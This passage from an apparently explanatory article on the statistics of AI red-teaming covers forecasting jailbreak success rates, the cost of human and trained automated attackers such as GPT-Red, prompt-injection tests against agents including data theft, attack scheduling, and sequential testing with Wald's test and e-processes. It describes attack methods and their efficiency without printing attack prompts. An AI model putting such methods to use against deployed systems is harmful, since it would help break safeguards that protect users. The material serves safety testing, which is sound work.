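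Dropping the unbroken requests from the fit makes matters worse, because without the hardest cases the model looks weaker than it is. The number of unbroken requests is informative even if their individual probabilities are unknown. Schaeffer and colleagues choose a distribution that puts the right share of requests below the smallest success rate the test can detect. Feng and colleagues' beta-binomial fit includes the unbroken requests automatically, and Biroli's main method treats them as hard requests whose exact difficulty is unknown.

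Biroli also tried a simpler method, which estimates each request separately and drops requests with fewer than three successes. The table shows the typical factor by which each method over- or underestimated the share of unbroken requests between 100 and 10,000 variations.

| Model and judging | Log-normal, all requests | Log-normal, hard requests dropped | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, main judge | 1.22 | 1.31 | 1.64 |
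| Qwen 7B, main judge | 1.23 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Qwen 3B, both judges agree | 1.05 | 1.47 | 1.25 |
| Qwen 7B, both judges agree | 1.05 | 1.67 | 1.40 |

Under the strict judging, the log-normal curve is either clearly better or clearly worse than the Beta, depending on how the hard requests are handled. The simpler method dropped 98 of the 400 requests for the 3-billion-parameter model under that judging. With the main judge, it dropped none for that model, and the error barely grew.

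Some requests may have a p of exactly zero, for instance because a filter always blocks them, and neither curve allows for this. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fixed share of requests never breaks, so the success rate levels off below 100 percent. If a sixth of the unbroken requests in the example were immune and the rest followed the same power law, the prediction for 10,000 attempts would fall from 85 to 77 percent. Under the strict judging, about a tenth of Biroli's requests were still unbroken after 10,000 variations, and these could be immune or very hard to break.

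A tester can reduce the uncertainty by spending a little more on the unbroken group. Another 1,000 attempts on each of 20 such requests, chosen at random, would cost $200 at one cent a sample. They would produce about four successes on average if p were 0.0002, and usually none if it were 0.00001. For a forecast 100 times beyond the measured budget, publishing the predictions of both curves would also be sensible, since little evidence yet favors either one on small samples.

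### Forecasts for requests nobody has tried

A developer may instead want to know what will happen when users send many new requests, once each. The danger then comes mostly from the requests that are most likely to cause a failure, and a large deployment will receive some with a higher failure probability than any in the test set.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) approach this with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. For a wide range of distributions, these values follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern. They convert each test request's p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extending the line gives the score that one request in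 100,000 should exceed, even if the test set contained only 1,000.

The line means that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. In an invented example, the top 1 percent of test requests have p above one in a million, and the top 0.1 percent have p above one in 10,000. The exponent of ten goes from −6 to −4, so it is multiplied by two thirds. Two more tenfold increases at the same rate bring it to about −1.8, so the worst of 100,000 requests should have a failure probability of roughly 1.7 percent.

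The method needs p for every test request, including very small values, which take many samples to measure directly. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead used the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, or a key word within it. A program can calculate this from the model's token probabilities without drawing any samples. But this proxy misses the many other sentences in which a model can give the same harmful information.

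The main test used 100,000 model-written requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts for two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to predict the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, but the probabilities ranged over many orders of magnitude and a minority of very bad forecasts raised the average. When 900 requests were used to predict the highest p among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

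As a baseline, Jones and colleagues fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Its forecasts were off by a factor of about 250 on average, and they underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the extreme-value method. Jones and colleagues call this baseline log-normal, but its poor results aren't evidence against Biroli's log-normal method, for two reasons. The baseline treats −ln p as log-normal, whereas Biroli treats p itself as log-normal. Biroli's forecasts also depend on the requests with the smallest failure probabilities, while those of Jones and colleagues depend on the requests with the largest.

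In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues replaced the single-sentence proxy with 100 to 500 responses per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and checked whether the key word appeared anywhere in them. The average error in the highest p was only a factor of about 1.5. They excluded substances for which a request already succeeded at least half the time in a set of 100, since a developer would not need a forecast for those. For the remaining substances, 75 percent of their predictions about whether any request would succeed at least half the time were correct.

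Angell and colleagues criticised the fixed-sentence proxy and in April 2026 tested forecasts based on estimates of the full failure probability, which they obtained by importance sampling. If F is the share of test requests with p at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds the threshold is

1 − F^n.

If one test request in 1,000 is above the threshold, for example, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of 1,000 new requests will be too. Angell and colleagues took their 7,725 rephrasings, 25 for each request, put a random 30 percent in the test set, and forecast the worst case among the rest. The forecasts were close to the outcome at several thresholds.

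This test was easier than a real deployment would be. The forecast covered a group only 2.3 times as large as the test set. The random split also put some paraphrases of nearly every request on each side, so the "unseen" requests were mostly new wordings of familiar ones. Keeping all 25 versions of a request on the same side would better show whether the method can handle new subjects.

Jones and colleagues made forecasts for larger deployments, up to 1,000 times the size of the test set, but a popular model receives billions of requests. They suggest drawing test requests from past use or a small trial release and updating the forecast as real requests arrive.

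All these forecasts assume that future requests will resemble past ones. SABER's forecasts have the same limitation, because changing the attack, target model, judge or set of requests can change α and β. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users' requests change, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. Such changes can matter a great deal. For example, extrapolating from FAR.AI's randomly assembled attacks on Grok 4.5 would not have predicted the much higher success rate of FAR.AI's expert.

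## Automated attackers compared with people and with each other

The gap between FAR.AI's expert and its random search showed that a test's result depends heavily on who or what does the attacking. The cost also depends heavily on the attacker, and most of it comes from a different source for each of the four main kinds.

| Attacker | Main cost |
|---|---|
| People | Skilled hours, paid again for every campaign |
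| Random search over a library of attacks | Calls to the target and the judge |
| General-purpose model, prompted to attack | The attacker's own tokens, plus calls to the target |
| Model trained to attack | Training, paid once, then tokens and calls |

In the cost equation given earlier, training adds to the fixed cost F, while a person's time goes mostly into b, the cost of making each probe. A developer who trains an attacker needs it to run enough campaigns to repay the training. The number of campaigns needed to break even is

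training cost / (human cost per campaign − automated cost per campaign).

Suppose training an automated attacker costs $500,000, a human campaign costs $10,000 and an automated one costs $500 (all invented figures). Each automated campaign saves $9,500, so the developer recovers the training cost after about 53 campaigns. If the target changes so much that the attacker stops being useful after 40, the developer will have spent more than it would have on human campaigns.

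Whether and when the trained model pays for itself also depends on the alternative. If a human campaign costs $350, as in the earlier example of seven hours at $50 an hour, the trained model never pays for itself, because each of its campaigns costs more than that. If the alternative is a prompted general model at $1,000 a campaign, the trained model breaks even after 1,000 campaigns.

The formula assumes that all campaigns are equally productive. Suppose instead that people succeed in 20 percent of campaigns and the trained model in 40 percent. Each success then costs $50,000 with people and $1,250 with the model, and the training pays for itself after about 26 automated campaigns.

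### OpenAI's trained attacker

The largest published attempt to train an attacker is GPT-Red, which OpenAI keeps for internal use. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026, *GPT-Red*) started from GPT-5.5 and trained it by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which an attacker and a group of defending models improve by competing. The attacker earned a reward when a valid attack worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting attacks and finishing their assigned tasks. The training used roughly as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models, so the $500,000 in the illustration is probably far too low for such a run.

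The main comparison with people tested attacks on GPT-5.1 in scenarios from a 2025 public prompt-injection competition. According to OpenAI's 15 July announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of the scenarios and human red-teamers in 13 percent. The paper describes the measure as an average attack success rate. If the human figure is an average over individual attacks, the share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeded could be well above 13 percent. The comparison also omits what each side spent, so it doesn't give a cost per success.

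Wallace and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 on these scenarios without any special training. When it had to write a single attack without testing it on the target, GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human red-teamers. When it could query the target and revise, it did significantly better, though not as well as GPT-Red. An untrained attacker therefore achieved part of GPT-Red's lead over people, so a tester deciding whether to train an attacker should compare it with a prompted model as well as with people.

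A second test suggests that training helps most on harder tasks. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 attacked a coding agent on ten data-theft tasks that GPT-Red had not trained on, with three runs each. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept succeeding. OpenAI adds that GPT-Red used fewer tokens. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also achieved all three of its goals in attacking a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office.

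Wallace and colleagues point out that people may still find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't cover. In training, GPT-Red received a goal and a fixed place to insert its attack, such as one search result, whereas a person can question whether that is the right place to look. GPT-Red also had less training on long conversations, images and jailbreaks that get past refusals, so its results on prompt injection may not carry over to those areas.

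Trained attackers can also settle on one small class of attacks. This often happened in early experiments with a single defender, and training against many defenders reduced it. When an early version trained against nine fixed models, the attacks it found for one model didn't always work on the other eight. A tester who has trained an attacker therefore still has to run a new campaign against each target.

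OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 as well as to test it, so testing alone doesn't have to justify GPT-Red's cost. But this training makes GPT-Red's tests of GPT-5.6 less informative. GPT-Red's average success rate against GPT-5.6 on the competition scenarios was below 4 percent, which could mean that the model resists prompt injection in general or that it has learned to resist GPT-Red.

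To help separate the two, Wallace and colleagues kept some material out of GPT-5.6's training, including the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, several datasets and all agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89 percent of the attacks in these held-out sets. Labeling errors account for some of the failures, but this range is a better guide to how the model handles unfamiliar attacks than the 4 percent.

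A separate experiment tested how much an attacker gains from seeing the results of its earlier attempts. The attacker was an internal OpenAI model without refusal training, prompted to make a GPT-5-series model break its instructions. It made either N independent attempts or N attempts in sequence, revising after each response. For the same number of queries, the sequential attacker succeeded on more tasks, and its advantage grew with the number of queries.

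The attacker makes fewer calls to the target, but as in any campaign, its attempts must run one after another, and together they count as one trial. The attacker also has to reread a growing record of what it has tried.

In *Red-Bandit*, Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025) trained ten small add-ons to a 7-billion-parameter model, each for a different style of attack. A safety classifier scored the attack prompts themselves, so training needed no calls to the target. During a test, a bandit algorithm chose among the styles, gradually favouring those that worked while still trying the others from time to time.

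That exploration lowers the success rate on the first attempt. On GPT-4o, the better version of Red-Bandit at one attempt succeeded on 36.6 percent of requests, compared with 48.2 percent for a rival called Atoxia. With ten attempts, the best version reached 93.3 percent and Atoxia 82.4 percent. Red-Bandit trailed Atoxia on five of six targets with one attempt but led on all six with ten. These percentages are probably too high, because Ziakas and colleagues counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success, as did the crude judge in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues.

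### How the unit of cost changes the ranking

An attack can use little of one resource and a lot of another. *Fair ASR*, published in August 2026, compares 11 attacks by the number of calls they make to the target. Each attack could make up to 100 calls for each of 200 HarmBench requests, stopping at the first success on each request. Attacks with a fixed set of templates stopped earlier if they ran out of templates. The table gives averages over five targets for five of the attacks.

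| Attack | Success rate | Average target calls |
|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM (model rewrites the request) | 98.7% | 3.9 |
| CodeAttack (eight fixed templates) | 90.7% | at most 8 |
| Best-of-N (random text edits) | 81.3% | 42.5 |
| TAP (model searches a tree of prompts) | 70.3% | 40.3 |
| PAIR (model revises one prompt) | 60.8% | 47.8 |

Here too, the ranking depends on the budget. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP had a higher success rate than the random edits after five calls (60.5 versus 43.5 percent) but a lower one after 100 (91.5 versus 96.0 percent).

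Counting only target calls leaves out the work the attacker does between them. ReNeLLM may rewrite a request several times before it sends anything to the target. In a second test, with a limit of 20 target calls, it averaged 18.7 calls to its own model per request and succeeded on 57 percent of requests. TAP averaged 49.6 such calls and succeeded on 39 percent. The eight templates needed no such calls and succeeded on 43 percent, but the call counts exclude the work people did to write the templates.

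To see how prices can settle the ranking, suppose one attack averages 4 target calls and 20 attacker calls per request, while another averages 40 target calls and no attacker calls. The first is cheaper as long as an attacker call costs less than 1.8 target calls. With a small open attacker and an expensive target, it wins easily. With an expensive attacker and a small target, it loses. (These averages are invented, and the comparison assumes equal success rates.)

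**Total computation.** In *Risk Under Pressure* (June 2026), Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues add up the computation used by the target, the attacker and the judge, including any gradient calculations. They estimate the operations in one pass through a model as 2 × parameters × tokens. They tested three attacks on ten small open models, with up to ten queries per request and ten random seeds. Their main measure is the average computation per request at which an attack first succeeds on half the requests. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on HarmBench, in trillions of operations.

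| Attack | Success within ten queries | Computation to reach half |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 97% | 38.9 |
| Templates | 94% | 22.8 |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient | 73% | 399.7 |

PAIR has the highest success rate, but the templates reach the halfway point with about 40 percent less computation. The same reversal occurs on two of the other models. Greedy Coordinate Gradient appears to need far more computation than its query count suggests, because each step tries 128 candidate prompts and calculates a gradient before producing one response for the judge.

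A larger model can cost more to attack even if it is no harder to break, because each pass through it costs more. The gradient attack cost about 20 times as much on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as on the 0.5-billion one. Ehghaghi and colleagues present this as strong protection, but most of the increase comes from running the larger model, which has about 15 times as many parameters and so costs about 15 times as much per pass. The template attack cost only 2.8 times as much on the larger model, partly because the cost of the judge doesn't grow with the size of the target.

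Which model looks safer can also depend on the attack, so a result from one attack may not hold for another. Extra safety training on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model raised the computation the template attack needed from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion operations. The gradient attack never succeeded on half the requests against the original model, but it did against the safety-trained one, after 189 trillion operations.

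**The risk of being caught.** Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, treat each extra call to the target as another chance for the developer to notice the attack. They multiply the credit for a success by

1 − 0.2 × (extra calls / maximum extra calls)².

On one Mistral model, PAIR scored 31 percent before the discount and 24.8 percent after it, while a single-call attack scored 25 percent both times. The reversal is weak evidence about PAIR. Its scores fell by exactly a fifth on all three targets, the maximum discount, because it always ran its full 20 rounds in these experiments. They would have fallen less if it had stopped at its first success. The weight of 0.2 is also a choice, and Menon and Cheng didn't measure how often extra calls lead to detection.

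An authorised tester doesn't need to avoid detection and should choose an attacker based on whichever resource will run out first. A developer who wants to estimate the threat from outsiders should compare attackers under the limits that outsiders face, and the ranking may be different.

### Time to the first success

*Helpful to a Fault* (February 2026) uses a statistical method from medical studies of patient survival to analyse how quickly an attacker succeeds. It measures time as the number of attack strategies tried before the first jailbreak.

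The attacker had up to ten strategies for each of 176 prompts, with at most ten turns per strategy. If all ten failed, the analysis counts the run as censored, meaning that the first success, if there is one, would come after the tenth strategy. Recording the run as a success at strategy ten would be wrong, and leaving it out would make the target look easier to break.

The standard tool for such data is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. If n_k runs are still going when strategy k begins and d_k of them succeed on it, the estimated chance that a target holds out through strategy s is

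(1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − d_s/n_s).

Suppose a tester starts 100 runs and 20 succeed on the first strategy. Access problems then end 40 of the remaining 80 runs, and 10 of the 40 still going succeed on the second strategy. The estimated chance that the model resists both strategies is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so the estimated chance of a success within two strategies is 40 percent. Counting the interrupted runs as failures would give 30 percent, and dropping them would give 50 percent.

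The estimate is unbiased only if the interruptions are unrelated to how hard the requests are. If testers abandon the runs that look hopeless, the remaining runs will be unusually easy and the estimate will be too high. This wasn't a problem in *Helpful to a Fault*, where every unsuccessful run ended at the same limit. With a common limit, the Kaplan–Meier curve is the share of runs that have succeeded so far. The method would help more in a test that ended early, such as 0DIN's test of Claude Fable 5.

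The paper reduces a curve to one number by adding up the share of runs that have succeeded by the end of each strategy, from the first to the tenth. The total is 6.0 if 60 percent of runs succeed on the first strategy and the rest never succeed, but 0.6 if the same 60 percent succeed only on the tenth.

Within ten strategies, the attacker succeeded on about 85 percent of the English prompts against Qwen3-Next, 68 percent against DeepSeek-V3.2, 60 percent against Gemini 3 Flash, 44 percent against GPT-5.1 and 29 percent against Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper also scores how much of the illicit task the agent carried out, from 0 to 100. Raising the limit from five strategies to ten added only 3 to 5 points to this score on every target. An attack designed for chatbots scored lower on all five agents than making the request once, which shows how much an attacker's effectiveness depends on the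 type of target.

The same approach can measure how a change in the attack affects its chances at each step. The hazard is the probability that the next strategy succeeds if all the earlier ones failed, and a hazard ratio is the hazard under one condition divided by the hazard under another. For Gemini 3 Flash, the hazard ratio for attacks in Urdu rather than English had a 95 percent interval of 1.18 to 2.08, so Urdu attacks tended to succeed sooner. For Qwen3-Next, the interval for Telugu was 0.44 to 0.74, so Telugu attacks tended to take longer to succeed. Only five of the 18 hazard ratios comparing another language with English clearly differed from 1.

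These figures cover only 44 tasks, each written in four versions to make the 176 prompts. Strategies also differ in how much they cost to run, because one may fail after ten turns and another succeed after three. A tester could run the same analysis using dollars or target calls instead.

### Which attack to try first

A tester who has 30 attacks but can afford only five attempts per request has to choose which attacks to try first. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (October 2026) compares four ways to choose the order. Each run stops at the first success or after five attempts. The simplest method ranks the attacks by their success rates on 50 earlier requests. Another gives GPT-4o those rates, the new request, and descriptions of the attacks and the target, and asks it to rank the attacks.

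The third method is Thompson sampling, a bandit algorithm that learns from results during the test. It keeps a Beta distribution for each attack, representing what the tester believes about its success rate. An attack with an earlier rate p starts with the parameters

α = 5p + 1 and β = 5(1 − p) + 1.

Before each request, the algorithm draws one random value from each attack's distribution and tries the attacks in order, highest value first. Each success adds 1 to that attack's α, and each failure adds 1 to its β. For example, an attack with an earlier success rate of 60 percent starts with α = 4 and β = 3, which gives an expected rate of 57 percent. After three failures, β is 6 and the expected rate is 40 percent. Because the draws are random, an attack with little evidence against it is still occasionally tried early.

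The fourth scheduler combines GPT-4o's ranking with the results so far. The table gives the share of 100 requests on which each method succeeded against GPT-5.2 within five attempts. The earlier success rates didn't reflect the LlamaGuard filter. In the last column, the schedulers faced no filter and had no earlier rates, so the first method used a random order.

| Scheduler | No added defence | LlamaGuard added | No earlier rates |
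|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier success rates | 77.0% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o's ranking | 79.0% | 28.0% | 55.0% |
| Thompson sampling | 77.6% | 25.4% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4o's ranking plus results so far | 79.8% | 34.6% | 61.0% |

With good earlier rates and no new defence, GPT-4o's ranking raised success from 77 to 79 percent, a difference of two requests. It also reduced the tokens spent on attacks from 3,535 to 3,357 per request, but the ranking itself used 11,885. About 90 percent of the ranking's input was cached text that the model had already processed. If cached tokens hypothetically cost a tenth of the normal price, the ranking would cost as much as about 2,300 ordinary tokens, roughly 13 times what it saves.

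The tester could probably do better by skipping the ranking and making more attempts. At equal token prices, the net cost of ranking all 100 requests would pay for about six more attempts at each of the 23 requests on which the simple method failed. Increasing the number of attempts from three to five had already raised that method's success rate from 69 to 77 percent. Ranking makes more sense when each attempt is expensive, as in a long agent episode.

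Earlier success rates can mislead when conditions change. After LlamaGuard was added, the top-ranked attack dropped out of the top ten, and the seventh-ranked attack became the best. Sorting attacks by their old rates then succeeded on only 19 percent of requests. The combined scheduler reached 34.6 percent and used about 2,600 fewer attack tokens per request, enough to cover the cost of the ranking at the same discount. Without earlier rates, Thompson sampling did best at five attempts and required no calls to a scheduling model.

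An old ranking may therefore be unreliable after a new filter, a new release or a change of subject. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* shows that learning during the test can recover part of the loss, but it uses up early requests. Learning also makes the result depend on the order of the requests. Across five orders, Thompson sampling's success rate within five attempts varied by 2 to 8 percentage points, depending on the target and defence, while the combined method's varied by at most 2. An adaptive scheduler may send different attacks to two models, so a gap between their success rates can come partly from the scheduler. To compare the models, a tester should send both the same fixed list of attacks and use the adaptive scheduler to look for failures that the list misses.

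## Sequential testing and when to stop

A tester can also save samples by ending a test once the results are clear. If 40 of a probe's first 100 samples are failures, another 10,000 would add little. Deciding when to stop is harder with less extreme results, because the confidence bounds and significance tests used so far assume that the tester chose the number of samples in advance.

### Why repeated checking causes false alarms

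A significance test produces a p-value, the chance of results at least as bad as those observed if the model is acceptable. A tester who checks the results once and rejects the model if the p-value is below 5 percent will wrongly reject at most 5 percent of acceptable models. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) points out that this guarantee no longer holds when the tester uses the data collected so far to decide when to stop.

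Suppose the highest acceptable failure rate is 0.001, and the tester checks after every sample and rejects the model once the p-value is below 5 percent. This happens if, for example, the model fails once in the first 51 samples, twice in the first 355, or three times in the first 818. Each of these results has just under a 5 percent chance of occurring if the model fails at exactly the acceptable rate, but any one of them is enough for rejection. Such a model therefore has about an 11 percent chance of being wrongly rejected within 1,000 samples and a 14 percent chance within 2,000. With no limit on the number of samples, it is certain to be rejected eventually, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

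Repeated checking can also let bad models pass. A tester who keeps sampling until the upper confidence bound on the failure rate drops to 1 percent can stop after 299 samples with no failures, 473 with one or 628 with two. A model that fails 1 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of passing at 299 samples, but about a 9 percent chance of passing at one of the three stopping points.

### Wald's sequential test

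In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published a solution, the sequential probability ratio test. The tester first chooses an acceptable failure rate, an unacceptable one, and two error rates: α, the chance of rejecting an acceptable model, and β, the chance of accepting an unacceptable one. The test tracks the likelihood ratio that Kaur uses, which rises as evidence builds that the model is unacceptable.

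Take an acceptable rate of 0.001, an unacceptable rate of 0.01, and 5 percent for both errors. The ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.001 = 10, and each sample without a failure multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. After every sample, the tester compares the ratio with two boundaries:

- reject the model if the ratio is at least (1 − β)/α = 19;
- accept it if the ratio is at most β/(1 − α) = 1/19;
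- otherwise, draw another sample.

The tester can work out the stopping points before starting.

| Failures so far | Reject if the latest failure came by sample | Accept on reaching sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 326 |
| 1 | – | 581 |
| 2 | 185 | 837 |
| 3 | 440 | 1,092 |

A run with no failures ends in acceptance after 326 samples, and each failure that doesn't end the test adds about 255 to the number of samples needed.

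Wald also gave a formula for the average length of the test. In natural logarithms, the boundaries are at plus and minus 2.944, a failure adds 2.303, and any other sample subtracts 0.00905. If the model is acceptable, the total falls by an average of 0.00674 per sample. The total ends at the lower boundary 95 percent of the time and at the upper one 5 percent of the time, so its average final value is −2.65. Dividing that by the average change per sample gives an average length of about 390 samples. If the model is unacceptable, the total rises by an average of 0.01407 per sample, and the same calculation gives about 190 samples. A test with a fixed sample size and the same error limits needs about 630 samples and allows up to two failures.

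These averages are somewhat too low, because the formula assumes that the ratio stops exactly on a boundary, while a failure multiplies it by ten and usually carries it well past 19. An exact calculation gives averages of about 415 and 250 samples. The fixed test can also end early, because a third failure decides the result, and an unacceptable model reaches that point after about 290 samples on average. Compared with a fixed test that stops early, Wald's test needs about a third fewer samples for an acceptable model and about 15 percent fewer for an unacceptable one.

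Savings of this size matter most when samples are expensive. *AgentAssay* (2026) adapts Wald's test to AI agents, where each sample is a whole episode. It cites the classical result that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer samples on average when the true rate is either of the two the test is set up to distinguish. The test has no maximum length, so a tester with a fixed budget needs to cap the number of samples and add a third verdict, "inconclusive", for tests that reach the cap without a decision.

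The judge's errors affect this test too. If the judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless responses, the test has about a 95 percent chance of rejecting a model that never fails.

Even with early stopping, clearing a safe model is expensive when the failures being tested for are rare. If the acceptable rate is 0.00001 and the unacceptable one is 0.0001, a failure still multiplies the likelihood ratio by ten, but a sample without a failure lowers it by only 0.009 percent. A run with no failures then takes about 32,700 samples to reach the lower boundary. At the illustrative price of one cent per sample, that is $327 per probe and about $102,000 for 313 probes, slightly more than the $94,000 for the fixed design.

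### Betting against a hypothesis

Wald's error rates apply when the samples are independent and share one failure probability. A red-teamer who changes the probe after every response needs a more flexible method, such as an e-process. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes an e-process as the growing wealth of someone who bets against a hypothesis.

Suppose the hypothesis is that no probe fails more than 0.1 percent of the time. The tester starts with an imaginary dollar and bets it on each sample, at odds that would be fair or unfavourable if the hypothesis were true. Wald's ratio is one such bet, which multiplies the tester's money by 10 after a failure and by 0.991 after a pass. At a failure rate of 0.001, the average multiplier is 0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × 0.991 ≈ 1, so the tester expects no gain, and at any lower rate the tester expects a loss. Steady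 growth in the tester's money is therefore evidence against the hypothesis.

Formally, *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) defines an e-process as a quantity that starts at 1, never goes below zero and, if the hypothesis is true, has an expected value of at most 1 under any rule for stopping. Ville's inequality follows:

chance that wealth ever reaches 1/α ≤ α.

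To see why, suppose the tester stops as soon as wealth reaches $20. Average final wealth is at least $20 times the chance of reaching that amount, and it can't exceed $1, so the chance is at most 5 percent. The tester can therefore check after every sample and reject the hypothesis whenever wealth reaches $20. The tester can also use all earlier results to choose each probe and the size of each bet, as long as both are settled before the next result is seen.

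A tester who wants to clear a model bets against the hypothesis that it fails at least, say, 1 percent of the time. If the tester bets everything on no failure, wealth grows by about 1 percent with each clean sample and reaches $20 after 299, but a single failure wipes it out. This is the zero-failure test described earlier. A more cautious tester, who expects a failure rate of 0.1 percent, needs 332 clean samples to reach $20 but keeps a tenth of the wealth after each failure.

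A betting test that starts with $1 can rule out a failure rate of 1 percent or more, at 95 percent confidence, once its wealth reaches $20. No betting strategy can get there with fewer than 299 clean samples in a row. If the model fails exactly 1 percent of the time, the probability of n clean samples in a row is 0.99^n. Average wealth can't exceed the initial $1 at that rate, so wealth after such a run can't exceed $1/0.99^n, which first reaches $20 at n = 299. For a failure rate of 0.01 percent, the minimum is 29,956 clean samples.

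### An audit with two opposed hypotheses

Zhou and colleagues use e-processes to analyse audits in which an auditor, either a person or a program, searches for a model's failure modes. They define a failure mode as a subgroup that makes up at least a set share of all inputs (5 percent in their experiments) and on which the model's average score is below a threshold. In each round, the auditor picks a subgroup, draws a random input from it and grades the response.

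The audit tests two null hypotheses. The *model's null* is that no failure mode exists. The auditor bets against it from the first round, and if the auditor's wealth reaches $20, the model fails the audit. The *auditor's null* is that this auditor's search will settle on a failure mode within a budget of m rounds. Rejecting it means the model has passed this particular audit.

The second test can't usefully begin until round m, because before then an auditor who is about to find a failure mode may have exactly the same results as one who never will. Zhou and colleagues prove that, before round m, a valid test's chance of passing a model that deserves to pass can't exceed the test's permitted error rate. A model can therefore fail early but not pass early, as in Wald's test for rare failures.

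If the model has a failure mode but the auditor is too weak to find it, both nulls are false. The audit may then pass the model without making a statistical error, because the verdict concerns only that auditor's search. A pass certifies the model itself only if the auditor's strategy is *asymptotically consistent*, meaning that whenever a failure mode exists, the search eventually settles on subgroups that score below the threshold. Under that assumption, as the budget grows without limit, the auditor's null is false exactly when the model has no failure mode.

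This condition is hard to meet in red teaming. Random sampling combined with a suitable learning algorithm can meet it when the inputs come from a known population, but nobody has shown that a jailbreak search meets it over all possible prompts. The guarantee also doesn't specify how large a finite budget has to be. And a jailbreak's wording may make up far less than 5 percent of ordinary use, so the jailbreak wouldn't count as a failure mode under this definition, however reliably it works.

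The main experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions, with simulated right and wrong answers. The threshold was 85 percent accuracy, the budget m was 40 rounds, and each audit could grade at most 250 answers. In the versions with a failure mode, the simulated model was weak at chemistry. An adaptive auditor, which wasn't given the subject of each question, retrained a small neural network after every answer to predict where the simulated model would do badly.

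The most powerful betting method sized its bets according to the failure rates it found. It also spread its stake over many possible starting times, so that losses while the auditor was still learning didn't leave too little for later bets. Auditors with a plan fixed in advance found the weakness much less often and frequently passed the faulty model. When there was no failure mode, every method usually passed the model, but the more adaptive auditors took longer.

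Some audits reached a conclusion after about 20 observations, and an auditor who already knew which subgroup was weak could reach one in 15 to 25. The audits could be this short because failures were so common. In the most severe case, the simulated model got 60 to 75 percent of chemistry questions wrong, against a permitted 15 percent. An auditor who knew this and bet on a failure rate of 65 percent would multiply the wealth by 4.3 at each wrong answer and by 0.41 at each right one. In an ideal run, these bets would reach $20 after about six answers on average.

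Suppose a safety test permits a failure rate of 0.01 percent and the weak subgroup fails 0.1 percent of the time. Even an auditor who knew the subgroup and its failure rate would need more than 2,000 samples on average, because only about one sample in 1,000 would be a failure.

Zhou and colleagues also audited a real system that extracts information about patients' social needs, such as housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88 percent of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58 to 100 percent across 28 categories. Eleven categories fell below the 83 percent threshold. The adaptive auditor came to sample the weak categories more often, with no advance information about which they were (the rank correlation between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled was −0.84). Here too, the failures were far more common than those that usually concern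 a jailbreak tester.

### What adaptive probes can prove

When a tester picks probes because they look likely to fail, the share of failures no longer estimates the model's average failure rate. An e-process remains valid because it tests the claim that no probe (or no sizeable subgroup) fails more often than a set limit. If that claim is true, the next sample's chance of failing is at most that limit, however the tester chose it, whether by Thompson sampling, a hunch or another model's advice.

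Kaur's rule that a whole campaign counts as one trial still holds for campaigns that find nothing, since clean responses to 100 probes don't rule out that another probe works. But when a campaign does find failures, each one is evidence against the claim that no probe exceeds the limit, and adds to the wealth.

If a tester runs a separate e-process for each of 1,000 probes and reports every one that reaches $20, up to 50 on average could be false alarms even if every probe is acceptable. To avoid this, the tester can split the original dollar, staking a tenth of a cent on each probe. The total is still an e-process, and the tester rejects the claim that every probe is acceptable when the total reaches $20. For one probe to bring the total to $20 alone, its stake has to grow 20,000-fold instead of 20-fold, which takes about three more failures if each failure multiplies the stake by ten.

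The claim is weaker still when the auditor writes the probes or has a model write them. Zhou and colleagues caution that a failure found this way may belong to a subgroup that is rarer in real use than the audit's definition requires. Likewise, a pass applies to the inputs the generator tends to produce, which may differ from those users send.

### How soon different methods stop

*CELEUS* (2026) compares the median number of graded answers that several methods need before a 95 percent confidence interval for a model's error rate narrows to 5 percentage points. All the intervals in the table come from e-processes, so the tester can check them at any time. The tasks were classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), answering multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and sorting news by topic (AG News).

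| Method | SST-2 | MMLU | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard e-process, random questions | 6,889 | 8,144 | 15,336 |
| Adjusted for a finite question pool | 3,844 | 5,110 | 8,298 |
| *CELEUS* | 3,156 | 3,242 | 5,840 |

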